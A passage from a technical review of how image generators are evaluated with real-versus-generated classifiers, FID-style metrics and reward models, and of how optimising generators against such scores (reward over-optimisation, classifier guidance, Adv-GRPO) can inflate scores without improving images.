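|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets from one generator (EDM) | 50.67% | 50.14% | 50.44% |
| ImageNet photographs and U-ViT-H/2 | 99.95% | 99.89% | 98.06% |
| ImageNet photographs and EDM2-XXL | 99.73% | 86.44% | 95.15% |
| U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 | 99.66% | 97.59% | 86.13% |
| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL | 74.91% | 57.35% | 59.57% |

Classifier accuracy on the control was about 50%, as expected. Nine of the 13 results for real against diffusion images were above 98%. StyleGAN-XL's images were no harder to tell from real ones, even though it had trained against a discriminator. You et al. point out that a discriminator must track a changing generator, whereas a new classifier has a fixed target.

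A ResNet-50 trained and tested on only the central 16 by 16 pixels of each picture was still 99.78% accurate on U-ViT-H/2. A patch that small rarely shows a recognisable object, so the network probably relied on texture or pixel-level traces.

### Model families and model sizes

The bottom two rows of the table suggest that accuracy depends more on how a generator was built than on how good its images are, so lower accuracy may not indicate a better generator. EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL are the smallest and largest models in one family. The larger one makes better images and has a better FID (1.81 against 2.91), but two of the three networks could barely tell their images apart. U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 have different designs and almost the same FID (2.29 and 2.27), and all three networks told their images apart easily.

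With 100,000 test images, even 57.35% accuracy is far above chance, and the ResNet-50's 74.91% means that the two EDM2 models differ substantially.

You et al. gave similar tasks to 19 graduate students with experience in machine learning, using 32 pairs of images per task. One task paired photographs with U-ViT-H/2 images, and the students had to pick the photograph. Another paired DiT-XL/2 images with U-ViT-H/2 images, and they had to pick the DiT-XL/2 image. For the EDM2 models, they had to pick the better image. The networks were far more accurate than the students on the first two tasks, and the students did little better than guess on the second. On the EDM2 pairs, the students did about as well as the networks.

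The paper's descriptions of these results seem to conflict. The introduction says that people agreed with the classifiers on the EDM2 models, but the caption of the results figure says that people showed the opposite trend. Both can be true, because the trends are opposite across the two tasks. The networks did much worse on the EDM2 models than on U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, while the students did better on the EDM2 models. Even so, the students did not find the EDM2 models easy to tell apart, and their results were comparable to the three networks' average of only 64%.

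The students' results are also hard to compare directly with the networks'. The students saw both images at once, which makes the task easier. If a network's scores for the two models followed normal distributions of equal width, 64% accuracy on single images would correspond to about 69% on pairs. The students also judged quality, while the networks learned to recognise which model had made an image, so similar percentages do not mean that both used the same features of the images.

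### The choice of classifier

A low accuracy can be misleading too. On CIFAR-10 images from EDM, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 96.25%, but the same network trained from scratch reached only 56.13%. A developer who tried only the network trained from scratch might have concluded that EDM was nearly perfect. Diefenbacher and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake.

In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025), Aczel, Vettor and colleagues trained diffusion models of one design on 19 datasets and tested each with six classifiers. The table shows results for five of the classifiers on two of the datasets.

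| Classifier | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.3% | 57.7% |
| Larger convolutional network | 85.1% | 97.7% |
| Small network on the frequency spectrum | 72.2% | 98.5% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, features fixed | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, fully retrained | 96.0% | 99.9% |

The CIFAR-10 generator scores much better than the MNIST one with the small network, but worse with every other classifier. Aczel and colleagues explain that small networks are poor at distinguishing a generator's mistakes from the natural variety of a complex dataset. Classifier accuracies on different datasets are therefore not comparable.

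The real and generated sets should also be the same size. Aczel and colleagues prove that if the two distributions are identical, the best possible accuracy equals the larger set's share of all samples. With nine generated images per photograph, a classifier that labels every image as generated is right 90% of the time.

### Removing detail from the images

A classifier may be right almost every time by detecting one trivial artefact, such as the checkerboard pattern in early GAN images. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested whether real and generated images also differ in other ways. They removed progressively more detail from both and trained new classifiers from scratch at each step. If a fine pattern like this were the only difference, accuracy should drop to 50% once it was removed.

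Since one network may miss what another finds, they usually trained a family H of three networks with different architectures and reported the best result. Their measure is

d = max |E[h(real image)] − E[h(generated image)]|,

where the maximum runs over the classifiers h in H. If H contained every possible classifier, d would be the total variation distance.

They used four datasets: MNIST digits, small celebrity portraits (CelebA), high-quality portraits (FFHQ), and GenImage. The table gives the best accuracy on FFHQ for StyleGAN2, a very deep variational autoencoder (VD-VAE), and a latent diffusion model (LDM). All the portraits started at 256 by 256 pixels.

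| What remains of the portrait | StyleGAN2 | VD-VAE | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| 4 by 4 pixels | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| 1 pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Outlines only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Map of facial regions | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

Accuracy was at least 98.9% on crops of single features, such as an eye or an ear. Results on the other datasets were similar. On MNIST, accuracy approached chance only when the digits were barely visible.

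The results again depended on the choice of network. On StyleGAN2 portraits at 16 by 16 pixels, the ResNet reached 67.2%, the DenseNet 77.6% and the vision transformer 86.2%. A study that used only the ResNet would have found a much smaller difference.

Some of the 50 to 55% accuracies that Rafi and colleagues describe as close to chance would still show a clear difference in a two-sample test. With 28,000 test images, the accuracy from guessing has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so the 52.6% for a single pixel is more than eight standard deviations above chance. Picking the best of three networks cannot explain an excess that large.

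Rafi and colleagues also ran two controls on MNIST. In the first, networks trained to separate random halves of the real digits stayed at about 50% accuracy. In the second, they made barely visible changes to real digits, such as reducing the 256 grey levels to 64 or adding very faint noise. A ResNet separated the altered digits from the originals more than 90% of the time. This makes it less likely that the networks missed a systematic difference when they scored near 50%.

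Rafi and colleagues give two reasons why chance accuracy would still not prove that two distributions are equal. An untested network might find a difference. A generator could also return copies of real images with tiny, patternless changes, in which case no classifier could do well on test images even though the generator had produced nothing new.

### How well the operations remove detail

The argument depends on whether these operations remove the artefacts. Downsizing reliably removes a fine grid only if the program smooths the image first. Otherwise, each pixel of the smaller image comes from only a few original pixels and may carry a trace of the grid.

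Blurring has a different problem. When Rafi and colleagues widened the blur from 10 pixels to 30 on CelebA images only 64 pixels wide, one network's accuracy rose from 91.7% to 96.2%. A wider blur is equivalent to blurring an already blurred image again, so apart from effects at the borders, it cannot add information. The network had evidently not used all the information in the less blurred images. It also still detected a strong signal in images that look almost uniform. Blurring makes fine detail fainter without deleting it, and a network can respond to differences far too faint for a person to see.

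The maps of facial regions and the landmarks come from other pretrained networks. Pixel-level artefacts in a generated image may slightly change those networks' outputs, even if the face has a normal shape. So the results for maps and landmarks are strong evidence of some difference, but weaker evidence that the generators produce faces with the wrong proportions.

### Format and source in GenImage

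On GenImage, a DenseNet could still separate ImageNet photographs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with 80.9% accuracy at 4 by 4 pixels, and with 68.6% accuracy even at a single pixel. These results should be interpreted with care because GenImage's photographs and generated images differ in file format and size. Rafi and colleagues cropped the photographs to squares, resized all the images to 256 by 256 pixels and saved them in the same lossless format.

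This removes the obvious differences, but the images had still been processed differently. The photographs were JPEGs, and resizing weakens compression traces but may not erase them. The amount of resizing also varied. A typical photograph shrank to about two-thirds of its height, a Stable Diffusion image to half, and a Midjourney image to a quarter. These differences could explain part of the accuracy at full size, but they are a poor explanation for 80.9% accuracy at 4 by 4 pixels, where each pixel represents a block of 64 by 64 pixels.

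A more likely explanation at that scale is that the two sets have different sources. Stable Diffusion did not train on ImageNet, and its images in GenImage come from prompts containing ImageNet class names. If it generates a large, centred fish for "goldfish", while ImageNet's goldfish often swim in crowded tanks, the overall colours will differ even if every generated fish is flawless. You and colleagues based their method on research into dataset bias, in which networks learn to recognise which collection a photograph came from. Real photographs from one collection can therefore fail a test against another.

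For GenImage, Rafi and colleagues also ran a control that split the photographs into random halves. This can reveal processing mistakes, but both halves have the same format history and source, so even a result of exactly 50% would not rule out differences in format history or source as explanations for the GenImage results. A more informative control would put photographs from another collection through the same steps. The FFHQ results are better evidence about generators because all three models were trained on FFHQ.

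Rafi and colleagues consider Midjourney the best of the four GenImage generators because classification accuracy was lower overall for its images. When they shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels, the DenseNet's accuracy was 78.4% for Midjourney and 91.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But when they cropped a 16-by-16 patch from the centre instead, the order reversed, with 93.2% for Midjourney and 76.1% for Stable Diffusion. Midjourney may match the photographs better than Stable Diffusion does in layout and colour, but worse in fine texture.

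### Frequent differences and large ones

Rafi and colleagues conclude that generated images are much further from real ones than people tend to think. But classifiers may mostly be detecting harmless differences. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which is right, because it depends on the total variation distance. This measures how many images would have to change for the two distributions to match, but not how much each one would have to change.

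For example, since accuracy is at most ½ + ½ TV, the 78.3% on StyleGAN2's landmarks implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 2 × 0.783 − 1 = 0.57. At least 57% of the generated landmark sets would have to change to match the real distribution, but moving the points by a fraction of a pixel might be enough. For the altered digits, accuracy of over 90% means that more than 80% would have to change, though a viewer would hardly notice the changes.

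An invisible change can also produce an almost perfect score, because small differences add up over many pixels. If the 196,608 values in a 256-by-256 colour image were independent and normally distributed, and a generator shifted each one by a hundredth of its standard deviation, an ideal classifier would tell generated images from real ones with 98.7% accuracy. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so this is only an illustration.

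The comparison of U-ViT-H/2 with DiT-XL/2 is the best evidence that real generators differ in ways that don't affect visible quality. The ResNet-50 told their samples apart with 99.66% accuracy, but their FIDs are almost equal and the students' accuracy was close to chance. If the classifier's accuracy measured visible quality, these two models would differ more in quality than EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL do.

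However, some of the differences that are harmless to a viewer may make generated images worse as training data. You et al. trained object classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only four labelled images per class. Replacing the photographs with EDM images raised the error of one training method, FlexMatch, from 4.97% to 5.85%, and that of another, FreeMatch, from 4.90% to 5.94%. When they instead added generated images to the real ones, FreeMatch's error fell slightly, to 4.68%.

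An accuracy near 100% therefore shows that nearly all of a generator's images differ from real ones in some way, but it shows very little about how they look. Accuracy after removing detail is more informative, but the ranking of generators depends on how the detail is removed. Among the three portrait generators, the latent diffusion model was the hardest to detect at 16 by 16 pixels and the easiest to detect from outlines. Rafi and colleagues suggest ranking generators by how much detail one has to remove before accuracy falls to chance, though they note that this takes far more computation than FID.

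### Using the classifier's evidence

Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, agree that accuracy alone is not enough. They trained a separate classifier for each of 40 generators and also computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. Their score is

SAS = a + a¹⁰⁰(1 − s),

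where a is the accuracy and s is the contribution of the median pixel, averaged over images and rescaled. A lower score is better. For a given accuracy, a generator scores worse when most pixels contribute little, as happens when the evidence is concentrated in a few places.

Saliency affects the score only when accuracy is close to 100%, because of the factor a¹⁰⁰. This factor is 0.006 at an accuracy of 95%, 0.37 at 99% and 0.90 at 99.9%. The score is therefore effectively plain accuracy for generators that are hard to detect, while saliency separates those that are easy to detect.

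Ristori and colleagues compared several measures with how often people misjudged whether an image was real or generated. Better generators cause more mistakes, so a good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with the error rate.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
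| Accuracy and saliency (SAS) | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.96 | −0.90 |

Of the three scores, only the combined one had a statistically significant correlation on every dataset. It was clearly better than the others on portraits but worse than both on CIFAR-10. Each dataset has only 7 to 13 generators, so the correlations are imprecise. The ImageNet result, based on 11 generators, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.91.

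The method needs no pretrained network and takes about 35 minutes per generator on one graphics card, compared with 25 for the DINOv2 distance. Each classifier is useful only for its own generator. When applied to images from other generators, it often classified nearly all of them as real, as frozen detectors do.

### FID and metrics with several feature spaces

Neither classifier accuracy nor FID is much use for comparing the best generators. Almost every generator is far from the real data when measured by classifier accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that the best generators now have a lower FID to the training images than real validation photographs do.

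Images can have a low FID without being recognisable. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until their feature means and covariances, the only statistics FID compares, matched those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for held-out photographs. Both values are high because the sets are small. A classifier trained on pixels would easily separate this noise from photographs.

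FID also depends on which real images are used as the reference. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that using more computation per sample made images visibly sharper but worsened FID on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. According to the paper, this mismatch is more likely when the reference images are widely spread in feature space.

Several groups have responded by combining feature spaces. Yang and colleagues' metric, FDr⁶, is a ratio of two Fréchet distances, averaged over six pretrained networks. The numerator is the distance from the generated images to the training set, and the denominator is the distance from real validation images to the same training set, so real validation images score exactly 1.

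The new metric, FDr⁶, can reverse FID's ranking of two generators. Yang and colleagues trained one version of a small generator to match real data in Inception's feature space and another to match it in the feature space of SigLIP2, a network trained on images and captions. The Inception version had an FID of 0.81 and an FDr⁶ of 10.81. The SigLIP2 version had a much worse FID of 7.71 but a better FDr⁶ of 5.85, and they judged that its objects were better formed. Their best generator at this resolution had an FDr⁶ of 1.89, still well short of real images.

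A better single network would probably not be enough to measure sample quality. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, trained a generator to match real images in DINOv2's features alone. Its distance in those features fell to 1.01, on a scale where real images score 1. The generator's lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but its typewriters still had implausible keys.

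They therefore measure quality with 14 networks and a sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the full distribution of features along many random directions, not just their means and covariances. Their best generator scored 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the previous best single-step generator. They trained it on features from ten networks, so at least four of the 14 were not used in its training. This makes the improvement more credible, although networks trained on similar photographs may miss the same flaws.

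Chen's alternative, ZID, still uses a single feature space but combines six statistics. It scored the optimised noise at 17.2 and held-out photographs at 0.86, where higher means further from the real data. To test whether a score could be due to chance, ZID repeatedly shuffles the "real" and "generated" labels and recomputes the score. None of 499 shuffles produced a score as high as the noise's. ZID can also indicate whether generated images vary too little or too much, which a classifier's accuracy cannot.

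These metrics score whole sets of images, but *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* also proposes a score for single images. The method converts each training photograph into 128 codes from a fixed vocabulary, replaces a share p of the codes with random ones, and trains a small network to predict the quality label exp(−20p). An undamaged image is labeled 1, and an image with 5% of its codes replaced is labeled 0.37. The training photographs have no human ratings, but the researchers chose the constant 20 because it gave the best agreement with human ratings on separate images. Like any classifier trained on artificial damage, the network may miss flaws that do not resemble that damage.

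Yang and colleagues checked their metric against human judgments, because a generator might score well on six networks without producing better-looking images. Seventeen participants compared pairs of image grids and cast 2,929 votes. They preferred images from the generators trained with the new method to images from the original versions, but preferred real photographs to images from the best generator in the study.

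## 2019 to 2026: generators optimised against the classifier

A score becomes less reliable once a developer optimises it, which is why Yang and colleagues needed human voters. Any classifier overrates some images and underrates others, and many of these errors cancel out over a fixed set of images. Fewer cancel out when a developer searches for high scores, because the search selects overrated images.

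Suppose every image has a true quality Q and the classifier's score is S = Q + E, where E is the classifier's error. Let Q and E be independent and each follow N(0, 1), so the average error is zero. If a developer generates 1,000 images and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error.

Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 images are out-of-distribution samples, on which the classifier's error has a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring image is then usually one of these ten. Its score is typically around 8, but its true quality averages only about 0.3. The developer ends up with a worse image than before because the search favours the images on which the classifier is least reliable.

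Researchers call it over-optimisation, or reward hacking, when a generator keeps raising a score that no longer tracks sample quality. Further gains sometimes do harm. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* links the problem to inputs that differ from a predictor's training data. According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, a flawed score does limited harm when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, but the risk grows when a generator trains on it.

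### Control classifiers

Drug designers were early to measure how much of a gain is specific to the classifier that guided the search. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, searched for molecules that a classifier would score as active against a particular protein. They also scored the molecules with two control classifiers that played no part in the search. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, who repeated the experiment, describe the three classifiers:

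- The optimisation classifier trains on half of the known molecules and guides the search.
- The model control trains on the same half, but with a different random seed.
- The data control trains on the other half.

Each of the three classifiers is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. A molecule that really is active should score highly on all three.

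Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times on each of three proteins. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a later summary of the study, reports that the optimisation score always rose faster than both control scores. The data control score sometimes fell while the optimisation score was still rising. It also lagged further behind than the other control score, so the choice of training data mattered more than the random seed. Many high-scoring molecules contained reactive or impractical structures, such as nitrogen–fluorine bonds. Renz and colleagues recommend stopping the search when the control scores level off.

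Langevin and colleagues argue that the gap does not prove that the search exploited the classifier. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training and added similar ones to get smoother estimates. The classifiers already scored these molecules differently. For the protein EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores (0.5 to 0.6) had data control scores below 0.2. A search that stayed among ordinary molecules would therefore produce a gap too, and the control scores during the search never fell below the range predicted from these differences. Each dataset also had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active.

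The same thing happens in the example with S = Q + E, even though none of the images is out of distribution. The best of 1,000 ordinary images scores 4.6 on the classifier used to select it, but would score only 2.3 on average on a control classifier with independent errors.

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed about held-out molecules. For one, they split the data so that each half contained one molecule from each pair of similar molecules. For the other, they used more trees and made each one less detailed. They also started the search from held-out molecules instead of a general chemical database. The gap almost disappeared, although it is unclear how much the new starting point contributed. Some of the molecules were still useless as drugs, with repeated rings and long chains of unlikely bonds. Comparing scores with a control classifier does not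 reveal errors that the classifiers share.

An image developer could use the same method by splitting both the photographs and the generated images in half and training a classifier on each half. Before optimising anything, the developer should measure how much the two classifiers' scores differ on held-out images at each score level. If the difference grows well beyond this baseline during training, that is a sign of over-optimisation. The comparison works only up to the highest score among the held-out images, but optimisation soon pushes scores above that.

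### Classifier guidance

Diffusion models can use a classifier's gradient while they generate an image. In classifier guidance, a method from 2021, each denoising step also changes the noisy image z in the direction that raises a classifier's probability for the requested class y. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the combined direction as

∇ log p(z | y) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(y | z),

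which follows from Bayes' rule, and calls the classifier's term the "adversarial gradient". Developers usually multiply this term by a scale s, which is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one image 0.90 and another 0.99, guidance favours the second by a factor of 1.1 at s = 1 and 2.6 at s = 10. If the difference between the two probabilities is an error, a larger scale amplifies it.

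*Guidance* (2022), an introduction to the method, points out that most of the information in an image has nothing to do with its class. The classifier's gradient can therefore point in an arbitrary or even adversarial direction.

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) worried that classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score by acting as an attack on classifiers, without improving the images.

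To find out, they removed the classifier. They trained one diffusion model both with and without class labels, then generated images by following

(1 + w) ∇ log p(z | y) − w ∇ log p(z),

where w sets the strength of the guidance. Ho and Salimans found that this traded FID against the Inception Score much as classifier guidance does. A generator can therefore raise classifier-based scores without using a classifier's gradient.

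This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, but it does not show that higher scores mean better images. The formula can also be written as ∇ log p(z | y) + w ∇ log [p(z | y)/p(z)]. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to p(y | z), the output of an ideal classifier. Classifier-free guidance therefore still favours images that a classifier would confidently assign to one class, and the Inception Score rewards that confidence.

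### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a score before its true quality falls. The score came from a reward model, a network that scores a generator's outputs so that the generator can be trained to raise the score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

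They compared two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, they measured the distance from the original model as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

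R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The α term describes the initial gain and the β term the growing loss.

The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, choosing from 148 answers gives d = 2 and a gold score of 1.0, the highest possible. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a gold score of only 0.75, even though the proxy score is higher. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

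Gao and colleagues found that α and β vary smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer can predict the gold score for a proxy of a new size. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic one. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the law. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, this version explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

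All of these experiments used language models. Optimising an image generator against a reward may also improve quality at first and then harm it, but there is no reason to expect the same constants, or even exactly the same formula.

### Human-preference rewards

For images, the most common rewards are models of human preference. People compare pairs of images, and a network r learns to predict their choices, typically through

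P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A human preference model is also a classifier, with chosen images as its positive set and rejected images as its negative set. In most preference datasets, both sets come from generators, so a defect that is equally common in both has little effect on the score. The widely used HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. An older model, the Aesthetic Score, uses a small network on top of CLIP's features.

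In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open text-to-image model, on several rewards. These included HPS, Grounding DINO (an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present), and a chat model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. They also tried HPS and Grounding DINO together.

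Each run mainly improved the measures most similar to its own reward. The two runs rewarded for matching the prompt produced simple scenes built around one object, and their aesthetic and preference scores fell. The HPS run produced images with vivid, over-saturated colours and matched the prompt less well. Its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps.

All four runs also produced deformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To check whether the rewards penalise such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which both images came from the same prompt but only one had a visible defect. The table shows how often each reward model gave a higher score to the image without the defect, with a tie counting as half a correct answer.

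| Reward model | Preferred the defect-free image | Tie | Preferred the defective image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

A coin toss would choose the defect-free image 101 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so HPS is no better than chance at this task. The Aesthetic Score is 2.4 standard deviations below chance. It seems to score the defective images higher, perhaps because they are more colourful. When Grounding DINO scores the two images differently, it is usually right, but it gives both images the same score in most pairs, since a badly bent tennis racket can still count as a tennis racket.

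#### A reward for visible defects

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, the best model in the table, from about 200 labelled images. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open chat model that accepts images, whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and used

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

as the score. They didn't change the model's weights. Instead, an automatic procedure collected the images that the model judged wrongly, had a language model suggest reasons and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. One of the resulting questions mentions lighting, the placement of objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

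If any of the 200 labelled images also appear in the 202 test pairs, the 80% figure is too high. The effect on training is better evidence. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each run and had GPT-4o rate the images on a separate benchmark. The table gives the ratings for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
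|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| All three | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training the larger model on HPS raised its aesthetics rating but made its images less realistic than before training, a clear case of over-optimisation. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above its starting level but removed most of the aesthetics gain. Hong and colleagues consider this an expected trade-off, since part of the aesthetics rating came from exaggerated colours.

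The smaller model's results fit Hong and colleagues' argument less well. HPS alone raised its realism rating from 0.355 to 0.452, although they saw deformed objects in its images. Either the images improved in other ways that outweighed the deformities, or GPT-4o failed to detect some of them. GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both chat models that accept images, so they may miss the same defects. On another benchmark, with different judges, the improvements were smaller.

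### Detectors as rewards

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *RealGen* that a candid snapshot can look entirely real and still get a low preference score. They used detectors as rewards instead of preference scores. This is an unusual test of detectors as measures because it shows what happens to an image's other scores when its detector score rises.

Ye and colleagues' reward for FLUX.1-dev was the sum of three scores, each standardised within a batch. The first came from Forensic-Chat, a chat model trained as a detector, which scores visible signs such as greasy-looking skin. The second came from OmniAID, which detects less visible traces, such as unusual noise patterns. The third measured how well the image matched the prompt.

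The detectors misjudged some images that the generator produced during its own training. Reinforcement learning needs random variation between images, and developers often stop the denoising early to save time. The resulting images were noisy and blurry, unlike anything in the detectors' training sets. Ye and colleagues therefore completed the denoising before scoring an image and confined the random variation to a few consecutive steps.

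To test whether the gains were specific to the reward detectors, they added Effort, a detector not used in training. They also asked GPT-5 to score single images and to choose the more realistic of two. In the table, a detector's score is the average probability it gave to "real", in per cent. The last column shows results when a language model also added detail to each prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | With prompt rewriting |
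|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat (reward) | 40.91 | 70.59 | 80.84 |
| OmniAID (reward) | 21.32 | 37.85 | 47.20 |
| Effort (held out) | 14.85 | 31.71 | 38.35 |
| GPT-5, single images | 43.03 | 92.79 | 96.73 |
| GPT-5, wins against real photographs | 12.61 | 43.41 | 50.15 |

Training raised the Effort score by about 17 points, as much as it raised the OmniAID score. If the generator had only learned to exploit errors peculiar to the reward detectors, the Effort score should have risen much less. The gain could still come from an error that all three detectors share, such as relying on the same faint trace. Training also lasted only about 230 steps, so it may have stopped before over-optimisation set in.

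Effort alone is not a good measure of visible realism. SDXL, an open model, had a higher Effort score (8.44) than GPT-Image-1, a much newer commercial model from OpenAI (5.70). But GPT-5 chose GPT-Image-1's pictures over real photographs 33.71% of the time, and SDXL's only 9.22%. The two measures also disagreed when Ye and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore instead of detectors. FLUX.1-dev's win rate against photographs rose from 12.61% to 22.96%, but its Effort score fell from 14.85 to 12.75.

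The pairwise results are therefore the best evidence in the table that the images look more realistic, but GPT-5 made the comparisons, not people. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-5 chose the generated image as often as the photograph. The images may look as real as photographs, or GPT-5 may have missed the remaining differences. Both GPT-5 measures would miss the same differences, so their agreement adds little evidence that the images look realistic.

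Prompt rewriting raised every score in the table but lowered the HPS score from 31.87 to 28.24 and PickScore from 23.58 to 21.75. Some of the drop may be because the rewritten prompts asked for different pictures. But a drop would also be expected if people often prefer a polished image to one that looks like an ordinary photograph.

### Retrained rewards

The reward models so far were frozen, so they could not adapt if the generator's samples moved away from their training data. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model during the generator's training, much as a GAN retrains its discriminator. They call the method Adv-GRPO and apply it to Stable Diffusion 3.

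When the reward is PickScore, they compare the average score of the current generated images with that of a set of high-quality reference images. If the generated images score higher, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network, using the reference images as positives and the current generated images as negatives.

For a real-versus-generated classifier, the density-ratio formula justifies this test. If p is the density of the references and q that of the generated images, the ideal classifier's average score for the references exceeds its average for the generated images by

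½ ∫ (p − q)² / (p + q) dx,

which is never negative. Generated images that outscore the references on average therefore show that the classifier is not ideal for these two sets. PickScore starts out as a model of preference, so for PickScore the test also depends on the assumption that people would prefer the references.

Mao and colleagues compared Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO, which uses the same kind of reinforcement learning but keeps the reward frozen. The two methods reached almost the same final score on the PickScore reward, 22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, up from 21.70 before training. But experts who compared the two methods' images on 100 prompts preferred the image quality of Adv-GRPO 70.0% of the time.

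Retraining did not remove all of PickScore's bias. Compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3, the Adv-GRPO images won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but lost on quality, which the experts judged by structure and the absence of distortions. Mao and colleagues therefore tried a reward without any preference model. They attached a small classifier to DINOv2's fixed features and trained it to separate the reference images from the generator's current images. It scores both the whole image and randomly selected patches, so local texture counts as well as composition. With this reward, the generator beat the original on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons and also did better on quality. Against Flow-GRPO with PickScore, it won 93.5% of comparisons on quality.

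Mao and colleagues generated the reference images with Qwen-Image, another text-to-image model, using eight per prompt. An ideal classifier trained to distinguish these references from the current generator's images estimates how much more common an image is in Qwen-Image's output than in the generator's, so it also rewards any flaw that Qwen-Image has more often. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen-Image often gives people overly smooth skin, and its images won only 18.25% of their comparisons with photographs. The human win rates show that Adv-GRPO improved on the generators it was compared with, but not that its images look more like photographs.

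When a further experiment used anime pictures as references, the same method trained the generator to draw anime. The reward went up because the images had become more like the references, so the increase is not evidence that they were better.

#### When to retrain

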